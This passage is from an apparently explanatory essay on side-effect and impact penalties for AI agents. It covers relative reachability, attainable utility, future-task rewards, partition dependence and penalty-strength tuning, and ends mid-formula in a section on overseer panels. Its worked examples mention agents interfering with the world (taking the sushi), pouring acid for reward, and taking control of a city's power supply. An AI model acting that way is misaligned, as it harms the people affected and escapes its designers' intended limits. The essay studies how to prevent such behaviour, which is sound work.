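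With two eggs, making the omelette gives a deviation of 0.75, and breaking the vase as well raises it to 0.875. The cook walks round the vase if 0.125β is more than 2, so β must be above 16. The cook makes the omelette if 0.75β is less than 48, so β must be below 64. With three eggs, the range shrinks to between 32 and about 55. With four eggs, β would have to be above 64 to protect the vase and below about 51 to allow the omelette, so no penalty strength does both. A penalty of one unit for each broken object would still work with four eggs, for any β between 2 and 12.

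The damage that the task requires therefore uses up some of the protection for everything else. This is a milder form of the fault in unreachability, where breaking a single egg uses up all of it. The milder fault can't appear in the Box grid because the grid contains only one box.

### Random goals

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent an *auxiliary set* of reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. The agent earns no reward for pursuing them, but it pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

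R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, λ is the penalty strength and ∅ is the no-op. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The numerator adds up how much the action changes each Qᵢ compared with doing nothing, counting both increases and decreases. The denominator is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on their overall scale.

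Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, it could collect 10 points under the first and 8 under the second. After breaking a vase, it could collect 0 and 9. The changes add up to 11, and the total after doing nothing is 18, so the fraction is 0.61. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 0.41.

Each goal counts once in the sum, but equal weights are meaningful only if the goals use comparable units. If the designer multiplies every reward under the first goal by ten, the agent's preferences under that goal stay the same, but the change measured for it grows from 10 to 100 and the fraction rises to 101/108, or 0.94. Dividing by the total cancels a change of units only if it applies equally to all the goals. The designer therefore has to choose the units first, and that choice determines how much each goal matters.

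In each trial, Turner and colleagues generated 30 goals, each of which assigned every state of the grid an unrelated random reward between 0 and 1. Nobody would want any of these goals, and the researchers didn't assume that the correct reward function was among them. The agents still completed their tasks while avoiding the side effects in most of the test grids, and five random goals were enough. This suggests that a random goal can help without resembling "don't have side effects", because otherwise the designer would need an enormous number of them.

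Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility. If each state has its own goal, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, the agent's best result under that goal is the state's reachability. Turner and colleagues tested both measures on their five grids. AUP, using the stepwise baseline and a model for simulating delayed effects, got the best outcome on all five. Relative reachability failed on the off switch and the rescued vase, but there it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to those choices and expect relative reachability to pass all five grids with the design choices they used for AUP. So the experiment doesn't show that a measure based on random goals works better than one based on states.

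However, using random goals takes less computation. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A room with ten vases and 100 positions for the robot has 102,400 states, and so more than ten billion pairs. AUP requires one set of values for each goal, so the designer can limit the computation by using few goals.

But breaking a vase in a large environment may barely affect how well the agent can do on random goals. The room of vases shows why, though this calculation isn't in the paper either. Suppose there are ten vases, and the agent is so patient that travel time doesn't matter. Under a random goal, its best strategy is to go to the reachable state with the highest number and stay there. The highest of N random numbers between 0 and 1 is N/(N + 1) on average. With all 1,024 states available, this is 0.999. Breaking one vase leaves 512 states and an average of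 0.998, a loss of only about 0.001. Breaking nine leaves two states and an average of 0.667, a loss of about 0.33.

Relative reachability gives its largest penalty for the first vase broken, while a penalty based on random goals is largest for the last. When many states are left, one of them is nearly always almost as good for a random goal as the state the agent has lost. People's goals are different, because someone who wants flowers in a particular vase doesn't get 99.9% of what they want from another arrangement of the room. The result doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' experiments, because their grids were small and their agents took travel time into account. But it gives a reason not to assume that random goals will work as well in a house as in a grid.

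### Tasks the agent may have to do next

Neither formula explains why lost options matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from an explanation: the agent may have to do something else later in the same environment, and nobody will reset the environment first. If the robot breaks the vase while carrying the box, it can't put flowers in the vase afterwards. They therefore add a reward for remaining able to do an unknown next task:

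r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Vᵢ(s) measures how well the agent could do at that task starting from state s. It is the average of γ raised to the number of steps the task would take. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s and 1 − γ otherwise, because the method treats each earlier step as having a 1 − γ chance of being the last. β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the present one.

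Each future task is to reach one particular state, and F(i) = 1/|S|, so all states are equally likely to be the next goal. Krakovna and colleagues think such simple tasks can stand in for complicated ones. For example, if the agent has kept two vases whole for two separate tasks, it can also do a task that needs both vases.

Rewarding the agent for keeping tasks possible creates a reason for interference. A task that needs the sushi becomes impossible once the person has eaten it, so the agent does better by taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a world with two states. In state 0 the sushi is on the belt, say, and in state 1 the person has eaten it. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and never returns, but the agent can hold it in state 0. The agent gains by interfering whenever

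F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal. Because the two states are equally likely, the agent takes the sushi.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*. The reference agent follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the beginning of the current task. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real agent gets credit only once both have finished. In a world without chance, this replaces Vᵢ(s) with

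min{Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)}

where s′ is the state the reference agent has reached. If the person eats the sushi while the reference agent stands idle, Vᵢ(s′) is 0 for every task that needs the sushi. Saving it earns the real agent nothing, so it leaves the sushi alone. The vase stays whole while the reference agent stands idle, so breaking it still costs the real agent its credit for flowers.

With this change, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Relative reachability subtracts max{0, Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)}, which equals Vᵢ(s′) minus the expression above. The agent can't affect Vᵢ(s′), so minimizing the penalty is equivalent to maximizing the reward. The future-task method therefore gives a reason for relative reachability's formula, but the future-task method saturates in the room of vases too.

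Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline policy removes interference when nothing happens by chance. Removing it is harder when, for example, a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and keep the vase whole on the others, so it needs to know whether the visitor will knock it over this time. A simulator can replay the same random events for the agent and for one following the baseline policy, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

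Their experiments compared the method with a *reversibility reward*, which rewards the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. This is the same as having only one possible future task. Besides Sushi and Box, they used a grid with a vase on the shortest path and two Soko-coin grids, in which the agent collects coins lying among boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, and so is pushing a box against a wall to save time. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and of side effects for the other grids.

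| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

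The reversibility reward protected the vase but failed wherever the task required an irreversible action, because after that action the agent had no reversibility reward left to lose. The exact future-task method avoided all side effects in the grids it could handle, and it needed the baseline policy only to avoid interfering with the sushi. It ran out of memory on the grid with three boxes. Only the neural network, which estimates the values instead of storing them all, could finish that grid, and it cut the side effects there by about two thirds.

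Even the equal weights were approximate in these runs. The agent estimated the average from a sample of ten tasks, and the network trained on goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. A state it had never visited couldn't be a training goal, so in practice the weights depended on where the agent had been.

### An equal probability and an equal weight

The fraction 1/|S| appears in both relative reachability and the future-task method, but means something different in each. In relative reachability it turns a sum into an average, with no claim that each state is equally likely to matter. The designer could drop the fraction and make β smaller to compensate. The random goals in AUP are also a practical choice, which Turner and colleagues defend by its results.

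In the future-task method, F is formally a probability. Krakovna and colleagues call their choice a "simple uniform prior", but they don't argue that people are equally likely to ask for every state, and they leave better choices of F to later work. A uniform prior would be plainly false as a belief about what people will ask a household robot to do, because its owner is far more likely to ask for flowers in the vase than for one chair upside down in the bath. The principle of indifference can't justify F = 1/|S|, because designers have plenty of evidence about what people ask for, even when they have no idea which side effects the robot might have.

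*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats each objective's weight as the probability that it is the true objective. It describes a game in which a person wants something from the agent but can communicate the objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent does best by staying able to achieve a wide range of objectives that the person might plausibly have.

Suppose the owner's next request will be flowers with probability 0.6, sweeping with probability 0.3 and tea in a particular mug with probability 0.1, and that each is worth 1. Breaking the vase then causes an expected loss of 0.6, and breaking the mug causes an expected loss of 0.1. With equal weights, each loss would be 1/3. If the owner gives up tea, the probability for the mug should fall. Relative reachability doesn't require its weights to change in response, because they don't represent how likely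 the owner is to ask for tea.

A designer can also set each weight by multiplying how likely a request is by how much it matters. A one-in-ten chance of needing a fire extinguisher, where having one is worth 10, then gets the same weight as a certain request worth 1. Equal weights might be right even when the probabilities differ, if the greater importance of the less likely requests exactly offsets their lower probability. But the designer would need a reason to expect this.

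### Whether spare options serve the goals people have

The case for equal weights is that different goals often require the same things, so it doesn't depend on anyone wanting an average state or a random goal. Turner and colleagues give the examples of spilt paint in a factory, which interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and expensive equipment that can make many kinds of widget. If breaking the equipment makes most goals harder to achieve, an agent that avoids interfering with arbitrary goals will probably also avoid interfering with the correct one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a hope rather than a guarantee.

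The success with five random goals suggests that a few goals can be enough in small grids, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single random goal prevented many side effects in larger ones. A few goals can be enough because a random goal assigns a number to every state. It therefore depends on every object in the grid, and almost any permanent change affects it at least slightly.

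Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) make a similar assumption in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* to measure how capable an agent is without choosing test tasks. They rely on an earlier result that more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the agent's average reward, provided that rewards are spread uniformly over states. Their estimates also correlated strongly with performance in text games and in web and tool-use tasks. Equal weights suit this purpose better than they suit an impact penalty, because the researchers want an average over many goals. The owner of the vase wants the penalty to protect a few particular goals, and a good average can hide the complete loss of one of them.

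Most states are also ones that nobody cares about. Suppose a cupboard contains ten old paint tins, each of which could stand on the shelf or on the floor. A robot that seals the cupboard for good fixes all ten tins in place. Relative reachability gives this a deviation of 0.999, compared with 0.5 for breaking the vase. A robot that had to do one or the other would break the vase, even if its owner had not opened the cupboard in years. The 0.999 also depends on the designer having described each tin separately. If the description left the tins out, sealing the cupboard would carry no penalty.

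AUP and the future-task method also protect the agent's own future options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Suppose a tall robot puts its owner's glasses on top of a wardrobe. The robot can still fetch them, so it has lost almost nothing, but the owner can't reach them. The paper instead proposes first ruling out what would be unacceptable for the person affected, then letting the agent pursue its own objective among the remaining actions.

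Designers can keep the formulas but give up the equal weights. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value access to some states much more than others, and suggest learning a separate weight for each state from human feedback. They suggest learning the probabilities of future tasks the same way. Turner and colleagues propose choosing auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. They imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it has learned from those jobs to penalize side effects in a more ambitious one. The robot would then avoid anything that interfered with cleaning, including kinds of mess that nobody had thought of.

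This requires the designer to supply some of the information about values that equal weights were supposed to make unnecessary, but much less than a full list would require. For example, a designer can know that vases matter more than old paint tins without foreseeing any of the ways the robot might break a vase.

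## How the division of outcomes changes the penalty

Sealing the cupboard of old paint tins gave a deviation of 0.999 because the designer had described each tin separately. If the designer had described the cupboard as one object, either open or sealed, the deviation would have been 0.5, the same as for the vase. Only the partition differs between the two cases. A probability, weight or penalty that changes for this reason is *partition dependent*.

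### Wine, water and chords

Mathematicians met this problem long before AI agents existed, because the principle of indifference can give several answers to the same question. Early writers on probability, such as Laplace, thought the principle too obvious to need a name. John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921.

Suppose a jug holds a mixture of wine and water, and all you know is that there is at most three times as much of either liquid as of the other. How likely is it that there is at most twice as much wine as water? The principle gives at least three answers:

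- The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. If every value is equally likely, the probability that it is at most 2 is (2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 0.625.
- The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and it must now be at least 1/2. The probability is (3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 0.9375.
- The share of wine in the jug lies between 25% and 75%, and it must be at most two thirds. The probability is (2/3 − 1/4) / (3/4 − 1/4) = 0.833.

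Each calculation divides the possibilities into equal intervals of a different ratio. Mixtures with between one and two times as much wine as water have a probability of 0.375 under the wine-to-water calculation, where their ratio runs from 1 to 2, but half that under the water-to-wine calculation, where it runs only from 1/2 to 1.

Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version in 1889. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

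A die has six similar faces, so it is easy to see that rolling it has six equally likely outcomes and that the probability of a six is 1/6. Somebody who divides the outcomes into "six" and "not six" and treats the two as equally likely gets one half instead. The designer of an impact penalty has to list the states of a whole room, which have no such obvious division.

### How the categories affect people's estimates

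The designer could instead ask people how likely or how important each kind of damage is, but their answers also depend on the categories in the question. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree showed why a car might fail to start.

A later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment. Students imagined 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and estimated how many of the delays were due to each cause. One group saw a full tree with six causes and a category for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw "pruned" trees, which left out three of the six causes. The table gives the average estimates.

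| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | left out |
| Starting system | 19.5 | left out | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | left out |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | left out | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | left out |
| Mischief | 5.1 | left out | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
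| All other problems, if students had allowed for the missing causes | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the first pruned tree should have put 46.8 delays under "all other problems", because that category now included the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They put 14 there and gave most of the rest to the causes they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. A designer who lists only a few kinds of damage may therefore underestimate both the unlisted kinds and the total.

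Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did the same task. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" rose from 6 to 21.5 when it should have risen to 44.1, about 41% of the necessary change, compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the exact figures mean little. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

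Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when the diagram split it into two. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest this happens because people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This biases their estimates towards equal probabilities for whichever events the question lists.

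Suppose a robot's owner has to estimate the probability that the next accident will involve the vase. The owner's considered opinion is 0.1, but their answer falls halfway between that and an equal share for each category. If the categories are "the vase" and "anything else", the equal share is 0.5 and the owner answers 0.3. If they are the vase and nine others, the equal share is 0.1 and the owner answers 0.1.

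However, a tendency to divide delays equally among the categories can't fully explain the results for the pruned trees. With four equal categories, 25 delays would have gone under "all other problems", but the students who saw the first pruned tree put only 14 there. They seem to have also forgotten the missing causes. Slovic and colleagues give this explanation, writing that what was out of sight was "effectively out of mind".

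The size of these effects is uncertain. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich varied the wording of a question about the weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, hotter or not, and pulls answers towards 1/2. Asking whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven and pulls answers towards 1/7. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the work with 603 participants in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They considered the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

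### Breaking a vase or deleting a file

An impact penalty applies the same formula to whatever list of states the designer supplies, whereas people can at least notice that a question is oddly worded. The following calculations, for relative reachability and then for attainable utility, don't come from the literature.

Suppose a robot has to carry a heavy box out of a study by one of two routes. On one it breaks a vase, and on the other it pulls out a cable, which deletes a file. The designer has recorded m possible positions for the intact vase and n possible versions of the file. The robot can freely move the vase between its positions and switch the file between its versions, but it can't mend a broken vase or recover a deleted file.

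Counting "broken" and "deleted" as one state each, the vase has m + 1 possible states and the file has n + 1, so the study has (m + 1)(n + 1). The robot can reach all of them from the baseline. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the n + 1 states in which the vase is broken. Under undiscounted relative reachability, which averages the lost reachability over all states, the deviation for breaking the vase is

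1 − (n + 1) / ((m + 1)(n + 1)) = m/(m + 1)

By the same reasoning, the deviation for deleting the file is n/(n + 1).

With nine positions for the vase and one version of the file, breaking the vase gives a deviation of 0.9 and deleting the file gives 0.5, so the robot deletes the file. With one position and nine versions, the numbers swap and the robot breaks the vase. At a penalty strength of 10, the difference of 0.4 is worth 4 points. The robot would therefore take up to three extra moves, at 1 point each, to save the vase under the first description or the file under the second.

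Neither description includes how much the vase or the file is worth. The number of positions might depend on how finely the robot's camera divides the tabletop, and the number of versions on how often a program saves its work. The engineers who made those choices probably weren't thinking about side effects.

Under undiscounted relative reachability, recording irrelevant details that the robot can always change doesn't affect the deviations. Suppose the robot can also repaint the walls in any of c colours, whatever happens to the vase and the file. There are now c times as many states in total, but also c times as many that the robot can reach after breaking the vase. The c cancels, so the deviations stay at 0.9 and 0.5.

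Recording more positions for the intact vase raises the penalty for breaking it, because all of those positions are lost when it breaks. Recording the broken pieces in more detail lowers the penalty. If the intact vase has m positions and the robot can sweep the pieces into any of b places, each recorded separately, the deviation for breaking the vase is m/(m + b). With nine positions for the intact vase, the deviation falls from 0.9 when b is 1 to 0.5 when b is 9 and 0.1 when b is 81, so a designer could make breaking the vase look almost harmless by recording the location of the pieces in enough detail.

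The partition can't reverse every comparison. Breaking the vase and also deleting the file gives a deviation of 0.95 under either of the first two descriptions, which is more than either kind of damage alone. In general, if everything the robot can still reach after one action is also within reach after a milder one, no partition gives the milder action the larger deviation. A third route that did no damage would therefore have the smallest penalty however the designer described the room.

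The partition matters when the robot has to choose between different kinds of damage, or between damage and task reward. Suppose the robot loses 2 points by walking round the vase. If the designer has recorded one position for the vase, the robot takes the detour when β is above 4. With nine recorded positions, that threshold drops to about 2.2.

### The same choice under attainable utility

If the designer instead uses attainable utility with random goals, and travel time doesn't matter, a robot that can reach N states can expect a best reward of N/(N + 1), as in the room of ten vases.

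With nine positions and one version, there are 20 states, and the average best reward is 20/21, or about 0.952. Breaking the vase leaves two states and an average of 2/3, so the expected loss is about 0.286. Deleting the file leaves ten states and an average of 10/11, so the expected loss is about 0.043. With one position and nine versions, the losses swap and so does the robot's choice. (Turner and colleagues also divide by what the agent could attain by doing nothing, which here would raise both figures by about 5%.)

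The partition has more influence here than under relative reachability. With the same 20 states, breaking the vase now counts about 6.6 times as much as deleting the file, instead of 1.8 times.

Recording wall colours also makes the vase less safe. With ten colours, there are 200 states at the start, 20 after the vase breaks and 100 after the robot deletes the file. The expected loss falls to about 0.043 for breaking the vase and 0.005 for deleting the file, because under random goals a loss of states counts for less when many are left. The robot still prefers to delete the file, but at a penalty strength of 10 it would now give up only 0.4 points to avoid breaking the vase, compared with 2.9 before.

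Using a different kind of random goal prevents this. Suppose each goal gives separate random rewards to the state of the vase, the state of the file and the wall colour, and adds them up. Breaking the vase then causes an expected loss of

(m + 1)/(m + 2) − 1/2

and wall colours have no effect on it. The loss is 0.41 with nine positions and 0.17 with one. The number of positions still matters, but the loss can never exceed 0.5. However, the designer now has to decide what counts as a separate feature. If the designer split the vase into its neck, body and base and gave each its own random reward, then breaking it would count as three losses.

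### What each remedy assumes

In 1973, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a way to choose between partitions. He argued that two versions of a problem should have the same answer if they differ only in details the question leaves open. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on either. Jaynes imagined throwing straws onto the circle from far away, and showed that the probability must then be 1/2. But Alon Drory argued in 2015 that the same requirements can give all three of Bertrand's answers, depending on how one draws the chord. Throwing a dart to choose the midpoint gives 1/4, and using a spinner to choose an endpoint and then a direction gives 1/3.

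Symmetry rules out some answers. Nothing in the wine puzzle distinguishes wine from water, so swapping the two names shouldn't change the probabilities. Spreading probability evenly over either ratio fails this test, which excludes 0.625 and 0.9375. Spreading it evenly over the share of wine passes and gives 0.833, but spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio also passes and gives 0.815. To choose between these, we would need another symmetry or some idea of how the jug was filled.

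In an impact penalty, symmetry can justify giving equal weight to things that are alike. If a room contains two identical vases, and one has nine recorded positions only because it stands under a camera, the designer should correct the description so that both count equally. But a vase and a file aren't interchangeable, so symmetry can't determine how much one counts relative to the other.

The agent could also learn which differences matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing relative reachability over a set of representative states instead of all states, for example by having the agent learn a set of policies that each reach a distinct state. They propose this to make the calculation practical in larger environments, but it would also change the partition. If the agent treated all nine positions of the vase as one representative state, breaking the vase and deleting the file would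 each give a deviation of 0.5.

This assumes that the agent learns to recognise the differences people care about. Moving a vase 10 centimetres to the left may make it look quite different to a camera, while changing one digit in a contract barely alters the image, even though people may care more about the digit. A learned partition would therefore depend on the sensors and the training data. It may well be better than the designer's own partition, but the designer would have to check it against what people want.

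Weights based on human preferences address the problem more directly, provided that they add up correctly. If the owner decides that losing the vase should count as 0.3 and losing the file as 0.6, and the designer then records nine positions for the vase, each position gets a ninth of the 0.3, and breaking the vase still counts as 0.3. Real probabilities of future requests work the same way. If the owner will ask for flowers in the vase with probability 0.6, dividing that request into roses and tulips doesn't change the total.

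Getting such weights from people is difficult. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people's choices, such as how they divided money among beneficiaries, also depended on how the options were grouped. The effect was weaker when people had relevant experience or strong preferences. An owner who loves the vase might therefore give it much the same weight on any questionnaire, but the owner's answers about things they had hardly thought about would depend more on how the questionnaire listed them. Many unforeseen side effects involve such things.

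Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each state from human feedback, but this could bring the same bias back. If the learning method starts with equal weights and receives little feedback, the weights will stay close to equal, and the vase with nine positions will again count for more. The designer can reduce this problem by asking people to compare whole outcomes, such as a broken vase and a deleted file, which doesn't require a list of positions, but somebody still has to think of each outcome first.

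A more cautious designer might use several partitions at once, much as someone facing complex cluelessness might keep a set of probability functions. Under one of the two original descriptions of the study, breaking the vase gives a deviation of 0.9 and deleting the file gives 0.5. Under the other, these values are reversed, so using both descriptions doesn't settle the choice. Taking the worst case doesn't help either, because it is 0.9 for both actions.

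If the set includes every possible partition, the worst case is no longer useful. A designer can bring m/(m + 1) as close to 1 as desired by recording more positions for the vase, and can do the same for an egg or a sheet of paper. Every irreversible loss then has a worst-case deviation of 1, so the deviation does not depend on the size of the loss, which is the same problem the unreachability measure has. To avoid this, the designer has to decide which partitions are reasonable and restrict the set to those.

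Testing several partitions is still useful if the designer reports the results separately instead of combining them into one number. In the study, the report would show that doing both kinds of damage is worse than doing either one under every description tested, but that the choice between the vase and the file depends on the description. The robot could then ask its owner about that choice and go ahead without asking when the descriptions agree. This assumes that the owner has time to answer and that the tests include the relevant descriptions. The tests can't include a feature that nobody has thought of recording.

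### Whether a penalty can do without values

Some of these remedies bring in human values, which raises the question of whether a penalty could work without them. In a discussion of an early version of Turner's attainable utility proposal, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values) and safe (able to prevent any catastrophic plan) while still letting the agent do something useful.

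Any two of the requirements seem easier to meet than all three. Shah's example was a penalty that is always slightly larger than the most the task could earn. It is objective and safe, and it met all but one of the requirements Turner had listed for a good measure, but the agent would never do anything. Dropping the penalty would be objective and leave the agent useful, but it wouldn't be safe. With enough information about values, the designer could hope for safety and usefulness, but would lose the advantage of not having to specify them.

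Shah also showed that attainable utility depends on the choice of goals. In his example, a room has a vase and a flowerpot, both broken beyond repair, and every auxiliary goal rewards the agent only for intact vases or flowerpots. The agent can't score anything under any of these goals whatever it does, so no action is penalized. Turner accepted this but thought that many other finite sets of goals would work in the real world, because power is useful for most goals.

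In response to the main argument, Turner said that his proposal used some information about values without anyone having to program it in. If people dislike what the agent is doing, they may switch it off, which would greatly change what it could achieve. The agent therefore has an extra reason to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. Shah liked this feature but doubted it was enough. He pointed out that an agent with such a penalty might not stop an asteroid, even if it knew people wanted it to. He added that the more the proposal relied on approval, the less it could be called independent of values.

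Turner also thought it was far too early to suggest that no measure could succeed. After two months of work, his proposal already dealt with several problems that had seemed impossible. He compared the pessimists to people who can't see how to build a general AI today and conclude that it will take thousands of years. Shah acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim and restated it more modestly, saying that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

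Partition dependence supports Shah's view of trade-offs between different kinds of damage. A designer can keep the penalty independent of values by taking the number of positions from the camera and the number of versions from the software, but then has no reason to expect the robot to choose as its owner would. If the designer adjusts the numbers until the robot saves the right thing, the penalty is no longer independent of values.

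The partition can also make safety and usefulness harder to combine. Suppose the only route through the study breaks the vase and the task is worth 50 points. For the robot to finish the task, the penalty for breaking the vase, which is β times the deviation, must be below 50 points. If the vase has one recorded position, the deviation is 0.5 and β can be almost 100. No deviation can exceed 1, so the penalty for all further damage can reach almost 50 points. If the vase has nine recorded positions, the deviation is 0.9 and β must be below about 55.6, so the penalty for all further damage can't exceed about 5.6 points. A designer who records the vase in more detail must therefore either stop the robot from doing its job or leave everything else with much less protection.

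But partition dependence doesn't prove that the three requirements conflict. Shah was mainly worried about catastrophes, and a catastrophe removes options of almost every kind. An agent that took control of a city's power supply would affect what people could do with vases, files and nearly everything else, so the deviation would be large under most partitions. This supports Turner's optimism, at least about detecting a takeover. A fixed partition might be enough to distinguish a catastrophe from ordinary housework, even if the penalties it produces for the vase and the file are arbitrary. For this to work, the designer must not have recorded the housework in so much detail that its deviation is already close to 1.

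## Setting the penalty's strength and testing the agent

The last number the designer chooses, after settling the baseline, the deviation measure and the partition, is the penalty strength β, which sets how much each unit of measured impact counts against the agent's reward.

Suppose a robot has to unblock a garden drain, and its reward depends on how fast the water runs afterwards. It can push rods through the pipe, which earns 20 points and has an impact of 2. Or it can pour in acid, which earns 100 points, kills the plants and has an impact of 20. The scores are

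- 0 for doing nothing;
- 20 − 2β for the rods;
- 100 − 20β for the acid.

Above β = 10 the robot does nothing. Between about 4.4 and 10 it uses the rods, and below 4.4 it pours the acid.

### A price or a budget

The designer could instead set an impact budget B, and the agent would get as much reward as it can while keeping its total impact within B. In the drain example, the agent chooses the rods for any B from 2 to just under 20.

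A budget doesn't penalize impact that stays within it. With B = 19, the robot would add 17 units of impact to the rods plan for a single extra point, whereas at β = 5 it would do so only for more than 85 points. But β doesn't cap impact. Suppose a fault in the reward function makes the acid worth 300 points. The acid then beats doing nothing at any β below 15. The rods beat doing nothing only at β below 10, where the acid scores far more, so no value of β makes the robot choose the rods. A budget of 10 still does, because it rules out the acid however much reward the acid would bring.

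Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty strength can be read as a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number from optimisation theory that replaces a limit on a quantity with a penalty per unit of it. In the faulty version of the drain example, the robot at β = 15 is indifferent between doing nothing and pouring acid. It could therefore choose by tossing a coin, which gives an average impact of 10 and an average reward of 150. A matching budget of 10 that limited only the average impact would make this coin toss the best plan, so the limit has to hold for every outcome.

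A budget on impact also differs from a limit on the task score. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* discusses low-impact agents together with *satisficers*, which don't try to push their score above a set level, because both put an absolute limit on optimisation. But a satisficer with a set level of 20 points could still pour the acid, because doing so also reaches that level.

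Neither adjusting the penalty's weight nor setting a budget for deviation helps when the deviation measure ranks the plans wrongly. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and loses β points for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one reaction releases 2 kilograms of poison, another releases 5 kilograms of oxygen, and both earn 20 points. The agent chooses the poison when β is below 10, and it never chooses the oxygen. A designer who gradually raises a budget from zero also gets the poison first.

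### Lowering the strength until the task gets done

Designers often start with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does the task. With the original rewards, the drain robot uses the rods first if the steps are small enough. But a designer who starts at β = 20 and subtracts 8 each time tries 20, 12 and 4, and the robot goes straight from doing nothing to using acid. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can happen with any fixed step size.

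Dividing β by the same number each time is safer if the designer knows a little about the plans. Suppose no plan can earn more than M points, a harmless plan earns u points with impact I, and every harmful plan has at least k times that impact. Then

- the harmless plan beats doing nothing when β < u / I;
- a harmful plan can beat the harmless one only when β < (M − u) / ((k − 1) · I).

With M = 100, u = 40, I = 1 and k = 10, these limits are 40 and about 6.7. The first is six times the second, so a designer who repeatedly halves β can't miss the safe range. With k = 2, the limit for harmful plans rises to 60, and a harmful plan may become worthwhile before the harmless one does.

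The designer can enforce the limit M by capping the reward, as Armstrong did by giving no reward for paperclips beyond the first thousand. The ratio k is harder to know because it depends on harmful plans that the designer may never have imagined. The trials should also be run in a simulator, because the designer discovers that β is too low when the robot does something harmful, such as pouring acid.

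### Adjusting the strength as the agent works

A strength that suits one situation may not suit the next. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, replaces the fixed β with one that changes after every decision. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of the options is always a cautious baseline action a₀. A panel of overseers, such as smaller language models, scores every option, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

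U(a) − βₜ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

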